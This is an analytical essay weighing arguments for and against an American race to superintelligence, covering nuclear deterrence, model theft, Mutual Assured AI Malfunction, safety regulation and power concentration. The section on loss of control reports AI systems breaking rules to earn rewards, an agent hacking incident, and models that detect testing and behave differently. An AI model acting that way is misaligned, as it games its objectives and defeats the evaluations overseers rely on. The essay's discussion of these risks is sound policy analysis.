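Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the country that built AGI first could turn its lead into domination, partly because new technology takes time to reach the battlefield. They cite research by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Even if an AI quickly designed a perfect interceptor, the country would still have to manufacture thousands of them, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would soon solve robotics, after which robots would build more robots. But the first factories would still take time to build, and the rival would be catching up in the meantime.

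A rival can also copy the leader by distilling its models or, quicker still, by stealing one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level cybersecurity scale on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. They say experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. Aschenbrenner also fears theft and concludes that America must lock down its labs, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the labs could do this soon enough.

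Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to domination. China has roughly 600 warheads, and a strike that destroyed 99% of them would leave six, enough to kill millions of people. An American president would have to trust a system that nobody could test against China's actual arsenal. A Chinese government that expected such a system would also have strong reasons to sabotage or bomb American data centres before it was ready. Aschenbrenner himself expects the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous", at least early on.

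An intelligence explosion might also leave nobody in control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country can't dominate others with AI it no longer controls, and that very fast development makes losing control more likely. They don't consider any of these objections conclusive, and neither side can rule out the other's scenario.

### The evidence from 2026

Aschenbrenner's argument about AI research looks stronger now than when he wrote it. He expected AI to do the work of junior software engineers within a couple of years and thought it could match the best AI researchers by the end of 2027. AI agents now write much of the code at the leading labs, so his first forecast was about right, and the second is no longer easy to dismiss. By September 2026 the Future of Life Institute was calling for immediate limits on companies' use of AI to improve AI.

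Hacking is the best available test of whether a lead in AI brings military power, because hacking needs no factories. The American government already treats the most capable models as a security matter. The White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks in June because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

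But America's lead in hacking has not given it anything like control over China, and Anthropic itself expects others to catch up with Mythos before long. An advantage in hacking is also hard to keep for later use, because a defender with a good enough model can find and fix the weaknesses an attacker hopes to use, and an attack reveals which weaknesses the attacker knew about. Much stronger systems might overcome these difficulties, but nothing that current systems have done shows that they would.

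The United States has also done less to protect its lead than Aschenbrenner expected. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls don't fit the security response he predicted. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary from December, estimates that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and China's military.

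It is therefore quite plausible that automated research will make a lead of months worth much more than it is today. There is much less reason to think that the United States could keep such a lead secret and secure, and hardly any evidence that it could use one to disarm a nuclear power. The benefits of winning might be real, but a government that races for them is betting that all three claims are true.

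### A world order shaped by a democracy

If one country is going to dominate the world, it matters greatly which one. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, has called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk the technology poses.

Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Every dictator so far has depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup. If obedient machines replaced them, and AI searched the whole population for disloyalty, a ruler would have little to fear from his own people. He cites China's mass detention of Uyghurs and its suppression of protest in Hong Kong as reasons not to trust the Chinese government with that power.

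He says he prefers democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and he doesn't base this argument on Americans having better ones. Free countries let people disagree, try different ways of living and correct their mistakes, and he wants the world to keep that ability.

But the same reasoning applies to a president who commands an army of machines. Elections and courts restrain American leaders partly because officials and soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and a government that had automated those jobs would no longer need their consent. Aschenbrenner writes that it would be difficult for "anyone" to resist using superintelligence to crush opposition, and puts his hope in the American constitution, but its framers could assume that a government needed many people to carry out its decisions. A race would also encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for legislators and voters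 to see what their government is doing.

President Trump gave critics another reason to worry in September when, according to Garekar, he wrote that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". A system that relies on this safeguard isn't designed to work under a bad president.

Supporters of racing can reply that America need only be a safer winner than China. An American government that abused superintelligence would at least have to overcome a free press, independent courts and fifty state governments, whereas the Chinese Communist Party already controls China's press and courts. Supporters can also point to the years between 1945 and 1949, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and did not use them to impose its will on the Soviet Union. That evidence is ambiguous, because the United States had few bombs at first, and its restraint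 may have had as much to do with what they could achieve as with its values.

Given the evidence above, I think that if either America or China is going to win, it would be better if America did. But this doesn't show that America should race, because racing also affects whether anyone comes to dominate and whether the winner's AI stays under control. Someone who thinks an American victory would be much better than a Chinese one could still prefer that neither country had that much power.

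### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner wants America to have a large lead partly so that it can use some of the extra time to work on safety. It could pause partway through an intelligence explosion, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it controllable. He thinks America could then use its position to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

The timing of a delay matters because safety researchers may learn the most from the most advanced systems. Methods that work on today's models might fail on much more capable ones, and researchers could also use capable AI to help with safety work. If so, a six-month delay just before superintelligence would do more for safety than one now, and only a country with a lead could pause then without falling behind.

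The history of nuclear weapons gives mixed evidence on whether leading countries really use their time this way. American physicists were discussing a hydrogen bomb by 1942, but the government gave it low priority while it alone had the atomic bomb. President Truman ordered a determined effort in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, and the United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952. Its secure lead had allowed the United States some restraint, and it rushed because it lost that lead. But a lead in missiles did not have the same effect, since the American build-up continued after the missile gap turned out to be in America's favour.

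AI companies have a mixed record as well. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and waited until March 2023 to release it, spending much of that time on safety work. It later promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a team studying how to control superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and cite a report that it had never kept the promise. By then its lead over competitors was much smaller. This fits the theory that companies are more careful when they are well ahead, but it also shows that they may break promises of caution when competition increases.

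In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted to slow down. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, adds that OpenAI's chief scientist thought no lab had solved the problem of controlling AI well enough to keep going at full speed. In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to control the pace of development.

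MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" with a slowdown and stop pretending they needed permission. A company can slow down by itself, but it will lose its place if another American company is only weeks behind, however far behind China is. No single company controls a country's lead over its foreign rival, so the government would have to slow all its leading labs together to use that lead for safety.

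The American government has so far shown no wish to use its lead over China to slow AI development. When a reporter asked Trump, the person best placed to make that choice, whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he gave the lead as a reason to carry on.

### Does restraint hand over the lead?

In September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. He told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China".

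Aschenbrenner argues that breaking an AI arms control agreement could be more serious than breaking a nuclear one. In the 1980s both superpowers had thousands of warheads, so one that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained very little. If they had disarmed completely, the first to build a few bombs would have had an enormous advantage. He thinks the situation on the verge of superintelligence resembles complete disarmament, since a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion might gain a decisive advantage within months.

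Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a rival's decision depends partly on what the leader does. They illustrate the incentives with a table in which each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. On these payoffs alone, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case for restraint therefore depends on the further claims that racing makes the rival more likely to race and that cooperation has its own benefits.

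America's choice could easily affect China enough to make holding back the better option. Suppose China had a 60% chance of holding back if America did, but only a 20% chance if America raced. Holding back would be worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to America, and racing would be worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. If America's choice had no effect on China, racing would be worth more. So the dispute is about how much American restraint would influence Beijing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they think no government could be certain of that.

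Johnson's argument also treats different kinds of restraint as though they would all reduce America's lead equally. A rule that held back every new model for a month of testing would reduce the lead in released models by a month, once, because research could continue during the tests. A rule that slowed research itself by a quarter would shrink the lead by three months every year if China kept its pace. A complete moratorium would shrink it by a month every month, or somewhat less if Chinese labs depended on copying American ones. The White House's ban in June, which withdrew two of the country's most advanced models for two weeks, falls at the low end of this range. The administration evidently doesn't believe that every delay would let China win.

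### Who has adopted the goal

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made its first recommendation that Congress "establish and fund" a program modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Congress created the bipartisan commission in 2000, and Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a commentary from the same week as the report, describes it as well respected in Washington.

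The proposal gave few details. Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that the commission stressed partnerships with private companies but offered no specific investment strategy. The commission's nearly 800-page report mentioned AGI only in the passages that recommended racing to build it. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the report gave no evidence for this.

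Tegmark (2024), who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the proposed AGI Manhattan Project a "suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* because nobody knew how to control AGI. He wanted the United States to strengthen its industry, science and defence with AI tools built for particular purposes.

Two of the commissioners were still promoting the idea to Axios in February 2025 (*US China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). The government came closest to it that November, when Trump launched the Genesis Mission, though this is a programme to speed up science with AI, not a crash effort to build AGI first. Scientific American reports that his order called the race for AI dominance "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" but set no defined budget, at a time when federal agencies had made massive cuts to research funding. *Trump Administration Launches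 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) explains that the Department of Energy leads the programme and wants it to double the productivity and impact of American research.

Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development on 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for one and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), a report from the Associated Press, he thought that unnamed "negative forces" were warning of dangers that would never materialise, that AI would do far more good than harm, and that winning would help deal with the risks. He accepted that some guardrails were possible but didn't specify any.

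He was more dismissive the next day. In a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, he called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. He also asked on social media when the leaders of any industry had requested regulation that could bankrupt them.

His allies have other reasons. Johnson accepts that AI needs some safety measures but wants companies to lead on them. Sacks suspects the companies of "regulatory capture", or using rules to keep smaller competitors out, and thinks they also fear lawsuits over cyberattacks. Huang considers the risks overblown, and his company profits when everyone builds as fast as possible. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, disagreed and called for Congress to help slow development.

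Trump and Aschenbrenner both want America to win, but for very different reasons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be extraordinarily dangerous and that a lead would give America time to be careful. Trump doubts that there is much to be careful about. An administration that followed Trump's reasoning could therefore build the lead Aschenbrenner asked for and never use the extra time to be careful.

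### Staying ahead or winning

Trump often describes the goal as keeping a lead. In July he said that the United States was "leading now China substantially" and would keep it that way, according to *US Ahead of China in AI* (2026). This goal is never finally achieved, because a country can be ahead one year and behind the next, as in shipbuilding or medicine.

Winning suggests an event that ends the contest, and Trump has not said what that event would be. On 4 December he called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world and said that whoever first achieved superiority in AI would win, according to the Russian outlet Life.ru's *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). But he also says that America already has that superiority, and if that were enough to win, the race would be over.

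The commission did name a finish line, acquiring AGI. But it defined AGI both as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and as AI that would surpass the best people at every task, and those levels could be reached years apart. It also didn't say why China couldn't acquire AGI a few months later. Sacks's commercial definition of victory is at least measurable, but it has no end point either.

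Aschenbrenner comes closest to describing an actual end to the race. He would offer China a deal once it was clear that America "will decisively win". The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on building its own. In this account, America wins when China's leaders conclude that they can't catch up and agree to stop trying.

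That outcome depends on what Chinese leaders believe as well as on what American AI can do. They would have to correctly judge a secret, fast-moving technology and trust a much stronger rival to keep its word. If they thought they were only a few months behind, or expected the promise not to last, they might keep building or attack while they still could. American leaders could announce victory too early, since they would also be guessing at China's progress.

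The choice of goal affects policy long before the race ends. A country that only wants to stay ahead can tolerate a capable rival and could agree to limits that preserve its lead. Winning in Aschenbrenner's sense requires eventually getting the rival to give up superintelligence, and being prepared to stop it by force if it refuses.

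## What are the dangers of racing, even for the winner?

A country that is prepared to stop its rival by force has to expect the rival to be prepared to do the same. Katzke and Futerman argue from this symmetry that racing defeats its own purpose. If superintelligence would let its first owner dominate everyone else, they say, then a race to build it would endanger every country involved, including the winner.

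### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that they think anyone who advocates racing must make. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, since otherwise coming second would be bearable. The second is that governments know this and put their own survival first, since a government that didn't know would have no reason to race. On these assumptions, a country would have to get through three dangers in turn before it could benefit from winning.

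The leading country would first have to avoid a war. If superintelligence could disable a state's nuclear forces, that state would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence and would have to act before the project succeeded.

Even if nobody attacked, the country would have to control the AI it had built. A system that could overpower China's armed forces could presumably overpower America's too. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that it is more likely in any world where racing makes sense. A decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap in ability, since rivals could match gradual progress. Methods of control that worked before the leap might fail after it, and researchers would have little time to find new ones.

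Even if the AI obeyed orders, only a handful of people might be giving them. They would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so America could lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

### Does the conclusion follow?

This argument shows that any race worth winning would be dangerous, but a dangerous choice can still be the best one. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that cared only about its own survival, and considered those outcomes equally bad, would go ahead.

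The answer changes if the government also fears a war. Suppose racing carries a 15% chance of a war that would be just as ruinous. The total chance of disaster from racing is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.85), or 23.5%, and holding back is safer. Holding back would also be better, even if nobody feared a war, if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%. So whether racing is self-defeating depends on the size of the risks and whether an agreement is possible.

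Katzke and Futerman think the risks are so large that a country should hold back even if it has little trust in its rival. In their illustrative payoffs, a country should show restraint if there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. But that threshold depends on the payoffs they chose, which make mutual restraint ten times as valuable as a race.

They also consider how a country might race without provoking an attack, and find three ways:

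- The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then, they reply, the rival wouldn't be racing, and there would be no reason to race against it.
- The country might hide its project. They doubt this would work, because data centres, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would all give it away.
- The rival might expect to win and so prefer to keep competing. This requires a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

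Even if a rival doesn't yet realise that superintelligence may be near, an advocate can reasonably argue for racing. A government might expect its rival to realise this in two years and hope to finish before then. The plan isn't far-fetched, since China's leaders don't yet act as though superintelligence is imminent. But a crash programme would probably alert them.

The point about a close race is harder to answer. Aschenbrenner wants a large American lead so that the country can pause to make its AI safe. But a large lead also makes an attack more tempting, because a rival that has fallen far behind has less to lose.

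An advocate of racing could also argue that a dominant country would not need AI that acts on its own. People might use superhuman AI only to design weapons and find software flaws, and make every decision about how to use what it produces. Such a system might be easier to contain. But Katzke and Futerman think much of the military value of superintelligence would come from its ability to act without people, and a country in a race would face pressure to use that ability.

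### How haste makes loss of control likelier

Alignment is the work of making AI act as its designers or users intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how a race affects this work using a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The model compares the level of ability that a developer can handle safely with the level its best system has reached. Safety research raises the first level, while ordinary AI research raises the second. The developer uses tests to measure how close the two are. If its best system is about to exceed the safe level, the developer has to stop making its systems more capable until safety research has raised that level.

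A race may leave a developer unable to stop, and much of its safety research would then lose its value even if the budget for it didn't shrink. A test that reveals a dangerous system protects nobody if the developer deploys the system anyway. Methods for containing AI that might be hostile also depend on the developer being able to stop, because most researchers who work on them expect them to fail above some level of ability.

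Racing also leaves researchers less time to study each system. If it doubles the speed of development, they have half as long to examine systems at any given level of capability and to use them as assistants. This weakens the argument that safety researchers need advanced AI to work on, because they also need time with it. A government could make up for some of the lost time by giving safety teams twice as much compute, but a racing country would be tempted to use that compute to get ahead.

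Having less time for safety work matters because evidence from 2026 suggests that developers don't yet know how to control their systems with a margin of safety. Rendall and colleagues describe AI systems that knowingly broke the rules meant to constrain them in order to earn rewards in training or on a task. They cite reports published in August by OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluator, on a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One cause is that training rewards a system for what it does, and systems with many different goals can behave the same way until circumstances change.

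A related problem for monitoring is that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. As evidence, Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models, and an earlier study from 2025. Since a model might behave well only because it is being tested, developers need longer and more varied trials to learn anything from its good behaviour. A company trying to save a month would cut those trials.

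This evidence doesn't show that a superintelligence would turn on its makers, since people investigated these systems and could still correct them. Experts are also divided. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. But a race makes AI harder to control, however difficult that turns out to be.

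### Risks that alignment would not remove

Loss of control is one of five routes to catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race would make likelier. By a catastrophe they mean the deaths of at least 100 million people, or something as bad:

- AI with the wrong goals takes power from people.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to seize power or do enormous harm.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
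- Rapid changes caused by AI damage one part of society after another until the whole system collapses.
- People hand more and more decisions to obedient AI because their competitors do, until nobody can take them back.

If each of these dangers independently had a 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 14%, and completely solving alignment would reduce it only to about 11%. The real chances are unknown, and the dangers are probably not independent. For example, AI that reliably obeys might make an AI takeover less likely but give a would-be dictator a better tool.

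Faster AI research would do little to prevent most of these catastrophes. A government can speed up AI research by buying more chips, but it can't speed up treaty negotiations, public debate or lawmaking nearly as much. AI might help with some of this, and there is evidence that language models can improve political discussion. But AI alone could hardly settle what China would accept from a victorious America. The dangers would also continue after the race. A winner that had controlled its first superintelligence would have to control every later one and keep them all out of the wrong hands.

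### Why a state that was losing might attack

Rendall and colleagues count war as one of three risks of an AI race, along with losing the race and losing control of AI. They think war could begin without anybody planning it. AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, and a weaker state that feared a sudden strike might let a machine decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was a step in that direction. One side might also secretly hack the other's forces. The victim would then enter a confrontation believing it was stronger than it was, so both sides would expect to win.

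Deliberate attack is a separate danger. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state could save itself from a rival's superintelligence without winning a war, by destroying enough data centres or chip factories to remove the rival's lead. It might hope to keep the fighting limited by using hackers or conventional missiles, which would make it more likely to attack.

Spying is safer for the lagging state than attacking, but it creates a problem for the leader whether or not the leader can stop it. If China can steal American models, it can keep pace, and America gains little by racing. Security good enough to prevent theft would take away China's peaceful means of catching up. It would probably also mean concentrating the project in a few places, which would be easier to attack.

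Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the players who were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This is limited evidence, because players in such a game know from the start that the technology will be decisive, and they don't have to live with the results.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that real governments would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until someone builds it. A cyberattack might not do enough damage, and a missile attack on a nuclear power over what looks like civilian research is hard to imagine. But Rendall and colleagues think leaders might take the risk if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

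Leaders have taken comparable risks before. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. He ran that risk over missiles that would have weakened America's position without ending its ability to retaliate. A government that expected to lose that ability would have more reason to take such a risk. An AI race would also make control of Taiwan more valuable, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

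### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt had earlier led the commission that wanted a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, so the idea doesn't come only from people who oppose competition.

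The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, however, states would disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeded, instead of punishing its owner afterwards.

A state's possible responses form an escalation ladder. It might begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a rival's training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to attacks on power plants near the rival's data centres, and then to missile strikes on the data centres themselves. It could also threaten targets unrelated to AI. mr beastly, who quoted the ladder on the forum LessWrong, thought it sounded like a hot war.

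The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists measures meant to keep the escalation ladder from leading to a real war: clear procedures for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is both a prediction and a recommendation. IAPS's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes the prediction that great powers will fear for their survival and use force to stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. If that is right, a country that races will face sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. The recommendation is that states make their threats clear and limited.

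#### Unclear red lines

Critics say MAIM lacks red lines, meaning clear thresholds that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that it has at least one. They say a state should act when a rival has a huge number of AI systems designing their successors without human help. They add that threats can work without exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

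The comparison with cyberattacks is limited because outsiders could easily miss the moment when AI took over the last part of a lab's research, whereas everyone would notice if the American power grid went down. Even the people in charge may disagree about when the research has become fully autonomous. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that the step from full autonomy to superintelligence could take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the step would take months to years according to most projections, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds if it turned out to be faster.

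#### Hidden and hardened projects

A threat to destroy data centres works only if progress depends on them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that progress always will, because better algorithms and chips will let developers achieve more with less hardware and spread their training runs over many sites. They conclude that MAIM could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it.

Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this limit. They claim only that MAIM could hold for some years, until states find something more stable. They argue that the best AI now depends on enormous buildings that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, on fragile supply chains, and on companies with lax security. Protecting all of this would slow a project down.

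A well-protected project raises a more serious problem. If a country fully secured its networks against hackers and saboteurs, its rivals would have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and giving up. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that hardened its project and refused to negotiate would have revealed its intentions, so other states could justify stronger action. They may be right, but the policy could then lead to the war it is supposed to prevent.

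#### Incentives to strike early

Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND object to MAIM because a state with poor intelligence might attack a project that was harmless or years from success. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from superintelligence itself. Any race would frighten the states losing it, and MAIM at least gives them steps to take before bombing.

This is a fair reply if states would attack one another anyway. If they wouldn't, a doctrine of sabotage as self-defence could make attacks more common by making them seem legitimate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM depends on each government believing that its rivals see advanced AI as dangerous enough to attack over. A government that didn't realise this could end up in a conflict it didn't expect. They can't say whether MAIM or an open race would carry the higher risk of nuclear escalation.

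Rehman and colleagues also ask why the threat of sabotage would deter a state that would lose its AI programme by obeying anyway, and so might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can still be useful if it only slows a determined state down, raises its costs and steers it away from the riskiest methods. Even that weaker claim undermines the American case for racing, because it implies that a faster programme would attract more sabotage and might not succeed any sooner.

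### Power inside the winning country

Katzke and Futerman agree with advocates of racing that a world dominated by a democratic America would be better than one dominated by China or Russia. But they doubt that America would stay democratic if it won the race, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could overpower everyone else in the country. That could be a company, the leader of a government project or part of the security establishment.

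They suggest that a safe system would have to refuse some orders from its own operators, as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. To design such a system, somebody would have to decide which laws or principles could override an order, who could change them, and how courts and legislators could check that the system followed them. A legislature might need years to answer these questions, and a rushed, secret project would probably leave them to the people running it.

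Going slowly wouldn't guarantee a better result. A company could concentrate power even without a race between nations, and a patient government could still give its leader an obedient army. Katzke and Futerman also raise the possibility that no institution could restrain the owner of a superintelligence, so the best available outcome would be a benevolent despot. If that is true, it is a reason for nobody to build one, quickly or slowly.

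An advocate of racing can accept all this and still think that American institutions with a 30% chance of failing are better than Chinese rule. But that risk reduces the benefit of winning. If an American dictatorship would be as bad as a Chinese one, a 30% chance of one reduces America's gain from beating China by 30%.

### Would safety rules give away the lead?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that if every country drops its AI safeguards to keep up with the others, none gains a lasting advantage and all become more vulnerable. Many politicians believe that safety rules help China. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three claims he finds in it: that a burst of unregulated development produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first brings more security than the lack of rules takes away.

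America's lead over China in AI shrank quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024 the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. This happened although America had about ten times as much computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment that year, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Followers also pay less than leaders. Matching the performance of GPT-3, an early language model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

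These figures overstate how quickly a lead disappears. When two models both approach a perfect score on a test, the gap between them has to shrink, even if one is much better at harder tasks. The figures also leave out unreleased models, and they come from a period before AI did much AI research. A lead could last longer, or matter more while it lasted, if AI research began to speed itself up.

Abiri expects weaker rules to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term. He argues that AI without safeguards could later help small groups make biological weapons that once required a state laboratory, and that in the long term governments would deploy AGI they couldn't control. Many of these harms would fall on the country that had dropped its rules, since its own companies would be releasing the models.

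#### Alexander's estimate

The blogger Scott Alexander wants America to beat China, and he argues that safety rules would barely affect its chances. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he considers the main American proposals, which would make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

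He estimates that the testing might cost a company $25 million, or at most 0.1% of the $25 billion to $75 billion it would cost to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delays and complexity would bring the total nearer to 1%. He allows another 1% for future rules, such as outside audits and devices that report a chip's location.

If America could train a model ten times as large as China's best without the rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large with them. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, so a 2% increase in costs would set America back by three to six days. If he were wrong about the costs and the rules added 10%, the delay would be two to four weeks.

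Alexander compares this with the effect of chip sales. In one projection he cites, America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were smuggled. Smuggling would reduce that to 10 times, and letting China buy advanced Nvidia chips could reduce it to about twice. He was writing before Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. David Sacks opposed safety rules and also worked to loosen chip controls, and Alexander finds it hard to see how fear of China could explain both positions.

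Safety rules might help America stay ahead. Security measures that keep a dangerous model from escaping also keep spies from stealing it, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. A small accident might frighten the public into demanding much harsher rules, so a modest rule that prevented one could save the industry time.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of these points but not the 1% to 2% figure. It argues that rules also slow organisations in ways that never appear in a budget. Facebook's legal department, for example, makes up about 2.5% of its staff but delays far more than 2.5% of the company's work. The reply also argues that how much a delay matters depends on the kind of race. If AI can improve itself, every month could matter when China is close behind, but even a six-month delay might be tolerable if America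 has a durable advantage in compute.

Alexander's estimate holds up reasonably well for the rules he considers, because a hidden delay several times as large would still be only a few weeks. But these rules mostly require companies to test their models and report the results. They don't require a company to stop when the results are bad, and a pause could last months or years. So Alexander shows that America could adopt much more safety regulation than it has without losing its lead, but not that it could adopt enough to keep a superintelligence under control.

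### How large would the risks have to be?

An advocate of racing can accept that these dangers are large, but must believe that racing reduces the risk of losing by enough to outweigh the danger it adds. That depends on how much worse a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a total loss of control, would be than living under a dominant China. The table shows how many times as bad as Chinese dominance a catastrophe would have to be for the added danger to equal the benefit of racing. Racing makes sense only if a catastrophe would be less bad than that.

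| How much racing lowers the chance of Chinese dominance | Racing adds 2 points of catastrophic risk | Racing adds 5 points | Racing adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 2.5 times | 1 time | 0.5 times |
| 10 percentage points | 5 times | 2 times | 1 time |
| 30 percentage points | 15 times | 6 times | 3 times |

Someone who thinks human extinction is ten times as bad as Chinese dominance could therefore support racing only in the bottom left corner of the table, where racing makes an enormous difference to who wins and adds very little danger. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad could support racing in most of the cases in the table. Katzke and Futerman assume that a government concerned only with its own survival would hold this second view.

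People have disagreed since the first atomic bomb about whether losing to an enemy is worse than risking human extinction. Arthur Compton warned in 1942 that Germany might get the bomb first, but when he discussed the possibility that a test would set fire to the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In the Cold War, others took the opposite view and said "Better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks and colleagues, who fear that officials in an AI race would reason like these Cold Warriors and accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI.

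The figures in the table also depend on what China would do if America held back. If China would still race at full speed, American restraint would make a Chinese victory much more likely and remove only some of the danger, because a reckless Chinese project would still be under way. If China would slow down too, racing would give America very little protection and create most of the danger. An advocate of racing who is sure that China will race can therefore accept almost everything said in this debate about the dangers and still want America to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such certainty about China is unjustified.

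America's lead also weakens the case for cutting safety work to win. A country level with its rival might have to make that cut, but America has about seven times as much computing power as China, so it could probably accept some delay and remain ahead. The more secure its lead, the less it would gain by giving up safety to extend it, and the more it would have to fear from an accident of its own.

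## Can a country press its lead and seek agreement at the same time?

A country that is well ahead can make concessions and still lead, so some supporters of American leadership want to extend America's lead over China first and then use it to negotiate limits on the most dangerous AI. The plan depends on China being more willing to bargain when it is further behind, and on America making a real offer once it feels strong enough.

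### Anthropic's two scenarios

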